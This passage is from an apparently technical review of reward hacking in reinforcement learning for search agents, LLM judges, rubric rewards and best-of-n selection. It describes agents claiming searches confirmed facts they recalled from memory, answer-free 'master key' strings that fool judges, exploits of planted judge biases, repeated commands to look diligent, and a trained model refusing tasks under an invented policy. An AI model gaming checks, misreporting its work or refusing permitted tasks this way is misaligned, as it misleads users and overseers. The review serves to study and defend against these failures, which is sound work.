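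Suppose λ is 0.2 and an agent gets the dam question again. It sends a valid query, but the search engine returns only opening hours and ticket prices. The agent writes that the search confirmed heights of 221 and 168 metres, which it remembers from pretraining, and answers 53. Both terms equal 1, so the reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1. A rollout that found the heights on a retrieved page would also earn 1, and GRPO would give both rollouts the same advantage. An agent that admitted it had found nothing would earn only 0.2.

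The answer in this example is right, but the habit fails whenever the model's memory is wrong or out of date. Users cannot easily spot the failure because they see a search either way.

Search-R1, an early method for training search agents, rewards only an exact match with the reference answer, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), so a correct answer from memory earns full reward even though searching earns nothing by itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for open models, instead gives a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls. This stops the agent from answering without searching, but a model that already knows the answer can run two unnecessary searches and get the same reward. Rufus-Air's developers acknowledge this gap and audit rollouts for such cases.

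### Tool-call hacking in DeepResearcher

Ma and colleagues call this behaviour tool-call hacking. They define it as an agent earning high rewards for format and correct answers while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. One sign they describe is that the agent settles into a narrow or repetitive pattern of calls. The other is that its reasoning stays the same after a meaningful change to the retrieved text.

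Their main evidence comes from DeepResearcher, a system that trains agents on live web search with format and answer rewards. They measured how evenly the agent spread its calls across tools, using normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K,

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. H is 1 when an agent uses all its tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. DeepResearcher's entropy fell during training. An agent trained with Proof-of-Use, the alternative that Ma and colleagues propose, varied widely at first and then settled at an intermediate value.

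Ma and colleagues also retrained DeepResearcher with more tools and called the result DeepResearcher+. It sent 94.6% of its calls to web search, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and 3.2% to the browser, which opens pages and extracts relevant passages. If a third tool took the remaining 2.2%, H would be about 0.22.

Low entropy could also reflect legitimate specialisation, since snippets may often contain the fact a question needs, giving an agent good reason to skip the browser. H measures only which tools an agent calls, not whether it uses the results. An agent that always used web search and read every result carefully would have an entropy of 0 without any tool-call hacking. An agent could reach an entropy of 1 by rotating through its tools and ignoring their results.

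Two other results make useful specialisation a less likely explanation. DeepResearcher+ had more sources than the original DeepResearcher but scored lower on five of seven test sets. When Ma and colleagues added a tool that was irrelevant to the task, DeepResearcher's score on the biomedical test BioASQ fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while the Proof-of-Use agent's fell only from 45.6 to 43.9. An agent that had specialised well should have ignored the irrelevant tool. These results show that the agent chose its tools badly, but not that it ignored what they returned.

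In a third test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool response with the single word "content" and left its structure intact. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check, which matches the definition of tool-call hacking. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the response as unhelpful and decided to try another tool. Ma and colleagues say that the pattern was consistent, but they show only one example and don't report how often it occurred.

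### How Proof-of-Use rewards evidence

Proof-of-Use attaches an identifier to every retrieved item. After each tool response, the agent must state whether the response helped and cite the items it relies on. The reward for a well-formed rollout is the average of three scores, and a malformed rollout gets −1.

The first is a citation reward. A step receives +1 if its tags are valid, the cited items exist, and the agent cites something if and only if it has called the response helpful. Otherwise it receives −1.

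The second, the evidence-sensitivity reward, tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the text. Let q be the probability that the model calls the real response helpful, and q′ the same probability after the training software alters the response. The reward is

s · (q′ − q).

If the agent found the response helpful, the software replaces the cited text with unrelated text and sets s to −1. A model whose probability then falls from 0.9 to 0.3 earns a reward of 0.6, while one that stays at 0.9 earns nothing. If the agent found the response unhelpful, the software inserts a plausible passage on the topic and sets s to +1, so the model earns a reward if its probability rises. In the main experiments, the software tested one step per rollout.

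The third score is for the answer. Early in training, it depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent's accuracy improves, it depends increasingly on whether the answer is correct.

These scores are also proxies. The citation check accepts any item that exists, even if it is irrelevant. The sensitivity reward tests the agent's verdict on the evidence but not its answer, so a model could learn to change its verdict when the evidence changes and still answer from memory. The inserted passages need not be true, so the reward teaches the agent to recognise relevance rather than accuracy. A language-model judge decides whether the evidence supports the answer, and such judges can also be exploited.

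### Results of Proof-of-Use

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on demonstrations from GPT-5, then trained it with GRPO, using eight rollouts per update. The training questions for Proof-of-Use came only from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language-model judge accepted.

| Test set | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher+ | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
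| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.6 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 54.5 | 61.2 |

Proof-of-Use averages 67.4 on the judged measure across the seven sets, compared with 61.8 for DeepResearcher and 60.2 for DeepResearcher+. Its lead is smaller on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, where it averages 57.2 against 53.9 and 52.6. DeepResearcher has a higher F1 than Proof-of-Use on TriviaQA and Bamboogle. Proof-of-Use was trained on a judge's scores, so some of its larger lead on the judged measure may come from learning what judges accept.

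The size of the gain also varies between question sets. Each set has 512 questions, except Bamboogle, which has 125. With samples this small, sampling error could explain a gap of two or three points, as on HotpotQA, but is unlikely to explain the gap of more than ten points on 2WikiMultihopQA.

The GPT-5 demonstrations alone cannot explain the gain, since an agent trained on them without reinforcement learning scored only 45.5 on HotpotQA and 41.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. But Ma and colleagues do not report an agent that started from the same demonstrations and then trained on the usual reward, so the effect of the new rewards cannot be isolated. The scores also measure accuracy, not reliance on evidence, so they support the claim of less tool-call hacking only indirectly.

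### Rewarding only necessary evidence

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards tool calls only when they supply evidence that a question requires. The agent answers questions about images and can crop an image, search by image or search by text. Before the main training, a stronger model studies trial rollouts and lists the evidence needed for each training question: what to find, which tool can find it and what information to extract.

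During GRPO training, a judge compares each rollout with this list. Extracting a necessary piece of information adds 0.7 to the score, and the first call aimed at a listed goal adds 0.3. A call that matches no goal subtracts 0.3, and a repeated call for the same goal subtracts 0.1. The software divides the total by the number of goals, halves it and adds it to the format and answer rewards. On a question with one goal, a single search that finds the fact adds 0.5 to the reward. Eight further calls, each counted as a repeat, would reduce this to 0.1.

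Long and colleagues then removed parts of the reward:

| Reward | Search accuracy | Visual accuracy | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.4% | 83.4% | 1.55 |
| Well-aimed calls only | 34.6% | 83.4% | 5.36 |
| Answer only | 58.0% | 85.1% | 3.11 |

The second version kept the answer and format rewards and also rewarded calls aimed at the right goal. It did not reward extracting information or penalise repeated calls. Its tool reward rose to about 1.6, while its answer reward collapsed after roughly 100 training steps. In one rollout, the agent had to find when the game *Stray* came out on Nintendo Switch. The first search returned the date, but the agent ran eight more searches for it before answering correctly.

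This version lacked two components, so the table cannot show which one prevents the collapse. In another run that rewarded extraction but did not penalise repeats, the answer reward stayed stable, which suggests that the extraction reward matters most. Adding the repeat penalty cut redundant calls from 13.5% to 1.0% of all calls in a sample of 300 rollouts per model.

The version with only an answer reward wasted calls but was almost as accurate overall as the full method, at 69.63% against 69.69%. Rewarding calls without checking their use therefore did more harm than not rewarding them. Training set size confounds this comparison, because the answer-only version trained on 3,859 examples and the other two on 7,774. Each result also comes from a single training run.

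### GPT-5.1 and the browser calculator

Decorative tool use also appeared in a deployed product, where GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and describes it as reward hacking.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often calculator hacking occurred in de-identified ChatGPT conversations, using another model to label each response. They found 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4, or about one in 2,800. OpenAI does not state GPT-5.1's rate in the text, but says it was the highest of any misaligned behaviour charted across the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.4 presented fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses, so GPT-5.1's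 calculator-hacking rate was presumably higher.

Before looking at these figures for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of 1.7 by replaying old conversations with the new model. The forecast was 21 times too low, mainly because the replay environment did not reproduce real conditions closely enough.

OpenAI first discussed the behaviour in December 2025, but its June 2026 paper and post do not identify a cause in training. A reward for browser calls would explain it, because entering a sum in the browser counts as a call. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) labels the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that citation requirements may have contributed. The frequencies alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

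### Exploiting the ranking function

The retriever's results have little effect on what the agents described so far do next. An agent could instead write text that ranks highly because of a flaw in how the retriever measures relevance. Evidence that agents do this is thin.

Many developers train query-writing models directly on search results. *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2025), for example, uses GRPO with a reward that combines NDCG@10, which measures how highly relevant documents rank in the first ten results, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first 100. If the relevance labels are sound, this reward leaves less room for exploits, because even an odd query that brings the right documents to the top achieves the intended result. *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise trains a model to rewrite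 documents, with the stated aim of making a fixed retriever rank them better for relevant queries. Its reward also discourages false matches with irrelevant queries.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, report reward hacking by a query writer. When they reproduced earlier methods with a fixed retriever, the models learned to copy the user's query unchanged. The original queries already scored 0.663 on HotpotQA, and many sensible rewrites scored lower. After Wang and colleagues penalised exact copies and gave the model a set of rewriting strategies, it scored between 0.689 and 0.696. The copying looks more like a failure to explore than an exploit, because it did not take advantage of a flaw in the retriever and better queries existed.

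The clearest case comes from TikTok's video search. In *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite queries, with a reward based on scores from the same relevance model that ranks videos for users. The rewriter learned to hack this reward by making its queries wordier. The reward metrics alone would have shown this as continued improvement, but an automatic check on the length and variety of the outputs detected it. Wen and colleagues later added a penalty for long rewrites.

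The reward already offered some protection against inflated scores. Apart from a small extra term and limits on its range, it is the relevance of videos that users clicked, raised to the power 1 + γ, divided by the relevance of videos they ignored. A rewrite that doubled every relevance score would therefore multiply the reward by only 2^γ, which is close to 1 when γ is small. The rewriter still learned to increase its reward by adding extra words.

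CoRe samples several rewrites for each query and trains the model to prefer the two highest-scoring ones over the two lowest-scoring ones, rather than using a policy gradient. The case shows that optimisation against a fixed ranking function can find that function's flaws, but it does not measure how often this happens in policy-gradient training.

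## Policy-gradient training against a fixed language-model judge

Tests and ranking functions can score only what a program can compute. For medical advice, essays or free-form answers, developers often use a language model as a judge, which reads the output and returns a verdict. The judge usually stays fixed while training changes the model it scores. Researchers have mostly studied this setup with single responses, but the same policy-gradient update applies to the final answer of a long agent rollout.

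In the simplest version, the judge receives a question, a response and a reference answer, and replies YES or NO. The training software converts YES into a reward of 1 and NO into 0. Suppose wrong responses of type k make up a share pₖ of all responses, and the judge accepts a fraction fₖ of them. The share of all responses that the judge wrongly accepts is then

Σ pₖ fₖ.

Validation measures this sum on responses from a model that has not yet been trained against the judge. Policy-gradient training then changes pₖ, unlike selection among a fixed model's outputs, and tends to raise it where fₖ is high. The sum can therefore become much larger even though the judge stays the same.

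For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of responses that consist only of the words "Thought process:", and the starting model writes such a response once in 10,000 attempts. The judge's error then affects 0.009% of responses, and a validation set of 2,500 responses has a 78% chance of containing none of these phrase-only responses. A training run with 120,000 rollouts would contain about 12 of them even if their frequency never rose. If reinforcement raises their share to 95%, the judge wrongly accepts at least 85% of all responses.

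### Collapse into an opening phrase

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across almost exactly this failure in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions using REINFORCE, with four samples per question, a small KL penalty and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. On 5,000 other questions, the trained model responded with only "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time, and nearly all the other responses were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

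Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten responses that contain no answer, which they call master keys. Four are a blank space or a punctuation mark. The others are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table gives each judge's false-positive rates over five question sets and its agreement with human graders on 500 ordinary responses. Cohen's kappa, the agreement measure, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

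| Judge | Agreement with humans (kappa) | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one key on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A judge's agreement with humans on ordinary responses is weak evidence that it will resist the keys. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agree with humans about equally well, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts the keys more than four times as often. These acceptance rates also do not predict the effect of training, because they do not account for how often the model being trained produces each key.

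Among Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters best combined accuracy with resistance to the keys, and false positives rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

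Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Repairing the judge

To fix this weakness, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 bad responses to an existing set of 160,000 graded ones. They had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each of 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence, which usually announces a solution without giving one, and labelled it NO. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set produced Master-RM-7B, which almost never accepted the ten keys, although none of them appeared in the added examples.

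Much of this improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same base model on those examples alone, had an average rate of 1.1%. The added sentences helped mainly in the worst cases, reducing the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, later tested the published Master-RM with new strings they had found by attacking other judges. Its false-positive rate averaged 1.00% on strings from other model families. When they counted a question as a failure if any string from a large pool worked, the rate was between 2% and 10%, depending on the question set. The ten original keys had produced at most 0.02% in the same test. The repair therefore generalised well, but a model that can try many strings could still find some that work.

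Li and colleagues also ran GRPO to see whether a model would find such exploits without help. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and repeated the run with ten random seeds. A run counted as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 responses. Five of the ten runs collapsed on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K. Across both datasets, 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty.

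After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on strings that had fooled it, no run collapsed on either dataset. The mean number of false positives on MATH fell from 655 to 42. This judge was not Master-RM, so the result supports this kind of repair in general but not Master-RM itself. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Retraining a learned reward model on discovered exploits reduced the rate of gamed coding tests from 56.9% to 32.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

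A judge can do well on a static test and still fail when used in training. General-Verifier accepted fewer than 4% of Li and colleagues' strings on every dataset, but all five training runs that used it as the judge collapsed. The trained model submitted truncated solutions without an answer, and General-Verifier made up an answer while grading them and then approved it.

### Errors in applying a rubric

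Many open-ended tasks have no single reference answer, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. If gₖ is 1 for a met criterion and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

R = Σ wₖ gₖ / Σ wₖ.

A response that isn't good can still earn a high reward, either because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes with a panel of three judges that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). When the panel and the training judge apply the same rubric to the same response, any disagreement comes from the judging. The panel also compares responses without the rubric, which can reveal faults in the rubric itself.

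Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. On responses from the starting model, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17.1% of medical criteria and 24.2% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 7.9% in both subjects. Both judges wrongly accepted criteria more often than they wrongly rejected them.

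Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini could occur without any new exploit, because random misjudgements make up a larger share of new credits as real improvement slows. But random errors would not explain why the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

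The judges' most common error was to mark a criterion with two requirements as met when the response satisfied only one, such as naming a drug but not the dose the criterion also asked for. They also gave credit for claims that the response only implied, and for text on roughly the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The mix also barely changed during training, so the trained model seems to have exploited existing weaknesses more often instead of discovering new kinds.

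Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a second judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same responses were without it. A shrinking gap suggests that the model has learned to meet the rubric without seeing it. The gap tracked the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within runs) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no such warning.

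### Planting known biases in a judge

Natural judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. Their reward was

R = J + 0.5 · b,

where J is the score from an ordinary rubric judge and b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response by itself. Because the software recorded J separately, the researchers could see when the total reward and the ordinary score diverged.

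Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice. Six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset produced hacking. Blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench did not, possibly because the model rarely produced those features there. The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the reward gap and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses had both passed a threshold.

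| Training set | Planted bias | Onset step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

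The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. Within each dataset, features with higher ratios led to earlier hacking, perhaps because training on good responses also made those features more frequent. The evidence is only suggestive because each dataset had just three biases. In the earliest case, hacking also began just eight steps after the measurement period, so the model may have started learning that feature before the period ended.

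Self-praise appeared last on both datasets but was no milder than the earlier hacks, and it left both models well below their starting scores. The HealthBench models that learned to use blessings or particular words still ended slightly above their starting score of 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the score on IFBench, an instruction-following test used for the VerInstruct models, from 31.7 to 33.3.

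Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find when hacking began from training logs. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bias or the separate ordinary score. The best version detected all six hacks, and its onset estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the hack spread slowly and had no sharp beginning. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six with each of four underlying models, but its average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. Every run in this comparison contained a hack, so the results do not give a false-alarm rate.

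### Judges of an agent's intermediate steps

A judge can also reward how an agent works, which gives the agent more ways to look diligent. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents on software and terminal tasks with rewards for completing stages of a plan. A program checks some requirements for a stage, and a language-model judge decides the rest. If a stage requires the agent to repeatedly try to fix a fault and test the result, the agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. *Lean4AgenticRL* gives this as an example and does not report how often it occurred.

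Let O be 1 if the task succeeds and −1 if it fails, and let S be 1 for an approved stage and −1 otherwise. Each step in the stage receives

r = O + 0.5 · S in a successful rollout, and
r = O + 0.2 · S in a failed one.

The software uses these rewards only when every rollout in a group has failed or at least 75% have passed. In other groups, it rewards only the outcome.

A separate program searches the tool calls for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing, to discourage calls that serve no purpose. A match caps the reward for that step at −1. A clean call earns no bonus, so the agent cannot raise its reward by making many calls that pass the checks. Because the checks apply fixed rules to the commands, persuasive text cannot influence them as it might influence a judge.

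Under this formula, the penalty is much stronger in successful rollouts than in failed ones. The score for a repeated command in an approved stage drops from 1.5 to −1 if the task succeeded, but only from −0.8 to −1 if it failed. In a failed rollout, an honest step in a stage the judge rejected gets −1.2, so the repeated command still scores higher.

The small weight of 0.2 also provides less protection than it seems to. The training method compares the rewards of steps from the same stage across rollouts and divides by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. If every rollout failed and the judge approved half of the steps, the rewards of −0.8 and −1.2 would become advantages of +1 and −1, the same advantages that a weight of 0.02 would give.

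Fixed rules catch only the patterns their designers listed, so an agent might avoid a repetition check by changing an irrelevant part of the command. But rules can still catch failures that a judge misses. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that removing a rule-based check from a judge barely changed its accuracy on ordinary responses (95.3%), but made it accept more of the responses that had no final answer (15.1%).

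Models that score each step of a written solution have similar weaknesses. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two of these process reward models, and neither changed its score much when the researchers rephrased a solution. When they paired solutions with the wrong questions, the Skywork model typically lowered its score by about 0.8, but the Qwen model often still gave a high score.

### What a stronger judge fixes

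In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge reduced the share of new credits that the panel rejected from 65% at the end of training to about 20%. Overall quality also fell less. Reference judges working without the rubric rated the model trained against GPT-4o-mini 2.26 points below the starting model on a seven-point scale, and the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B 0.95 points below. In science, the decline shrank from 1.65 to 0.31 points.

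The rubric appears to cause the remaining decline. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the trained model was preferred on 85.8% of prompts when the panel used the rubric. Without it, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A more accurate judge would still reward a long list of relevant facts, because the rubric gives credit for them. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with reweighted rubrics, so the rubric's weighting is a plausible but untested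 explanation. They also ran each configuration only once.

Making the judge reason before it scores can produce a different failure. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. Training against judges that scored immediately led to severe reward hacking at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although larger judges delayed it. Training Llama-3.1-8B against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first produced a model that the reference judge also scored highly. Ordinary validation would have favoured the wrong judge, since the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately agreed slightly better with the reference (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect).

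But the high-scoring Llama model had learned to refuse requests. It cited an invented policy that banned the task, wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, and added a favourable assessment of its refusal. The researchers read 100 responses and consistently found this pattern. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target it, but this didn't work. The model also won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and ranked above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5.

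An exploit learned from one judge can therefore fool stronger judges that were not used in training, which also limits what a panel of judges can establish. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human experts on individual criteria but do not rule out errors that the panel shares with the training judges. Any exploit that fooled both would appear in their results as real improvement.

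## Best-of-n selection against imperfect tests and reward models

Best-of-n selection returns the highest-scoring of n outputs without changing the model, so an experimenter can vary n alone. Developers use it with agents as well as with single answers. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the software engineering systems R2E-Gym and CodeMonkeys run an agent many times and select among the rollouts.

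### Inflated scores and rare exploits

Suppose n candidates are equally good, and the evaluator adds a random error to each score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The candidate with the luckiest error wins. If Φ(z) is the probability that one standard normal error falls below z, the largest of n errors falls below z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ. With φ as the normal density, the average of the largest error is

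∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz,

which is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality by about 1.54s at n = 10 and 2.51s at n = 100. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

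The inflation does no harm in this case, because any other candidate would have been just as good. When candidates differ in quality, selection favours both quality and luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real part of the winner's score advantage is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

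With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. True quality still rises with n, but more slowly than the score.

When a test or reward model has a systematic error, best-of-n is more likely to select an output that exploits it as n grows. Suppose each output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an exploit that outscores every honest output. The chance that best-of-n returns the exploit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 0.001, which is 1% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 1,000. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), Gui, Shao and colleagues calculate that at n = 64 about half of all selected outputs come from the top 1% of the score distribution, a region that average accuracy hardly measures.

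### A worked example with five outputs

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A model can produce only five outputs, and two faulty evaluators score them:

| Output | Probability | True reward | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
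| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Evaluator A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Evaluator B overrates the most common output, a, which is worthless. To find the probability that best-of-n returns output i, rank the outputs by score and let Fᵢ be the total probability of output i and everything ranked below it. All n candidates fall at or below output i with probability Fᵢⁿ, so output i wins with probability Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ. The formula gives these averages:

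| n | Score under A | True reward under A | Score under B | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.751 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.847 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

Under evaluator A, small samples rarely contain d or e, so selection mostly replaces bad outputs with c. True reward peaks at about 0.680 when n is 8, then falls towards 0.100 as more samples contain e. Under evaluator B, the exploit already makes up half of the model's outputs, so drawing even a second output lowers true reward. Limiting n would help under A, but under B it is best not to select at all.

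Wahi also applies two other idealised optimisers to the same outputs. The first, which represents training the weights, can shift probability freely towards high scores. Under A, its true reward peaks at about 0.666 and drops to 0.398 at the strongest setting. The second, which represents changing a prompt, can change the probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount. That restriction keeps it from concentrating on e, and it ends with a true reward of 0.603 under A. Under B, its true reward falls to 0.042 because the restriction does not keep it away from a common exploit.

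### When more samples reduce quality

The same reasoning extends to a model with any number of outputs. Let u be an output's score rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at that rank. The largest of n random ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the winner's expected true reward is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight moves to the highest ranks. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, that is, if some outputs with higher scores are worse on average than others with lower scores.

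Khalaf and colleagues find that as n increases, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that the curve never turns more than once, but this holds only if Q turns at most once. Gui and colleagues show more generally that V has no more turns than Q, so an evaluator whose top ranks alternate between good and bad outputs could produce several turns.

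Random error can also cause a decline if extreme errors are common enough. For errors that do not depend on quality, Gui and colleagues find that true reward keeps rising with more samples if the errors are normally distributed. It levels off with Laplace errors, which are extreme more often. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score eventually provides almost no information about quality, and the selected output is no better on average than a random one.

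Normal errors become harmful when bad outputs have more variable scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model the scores of correct and wrong answers as two normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, selection works at first and later fails. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

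n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. Reducing the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. The formula is approximate and does not account for how many of the candidates are correct. But it suggests that a developer who knows only an evaluator's average accuracy has little basis for choosing a safe n.

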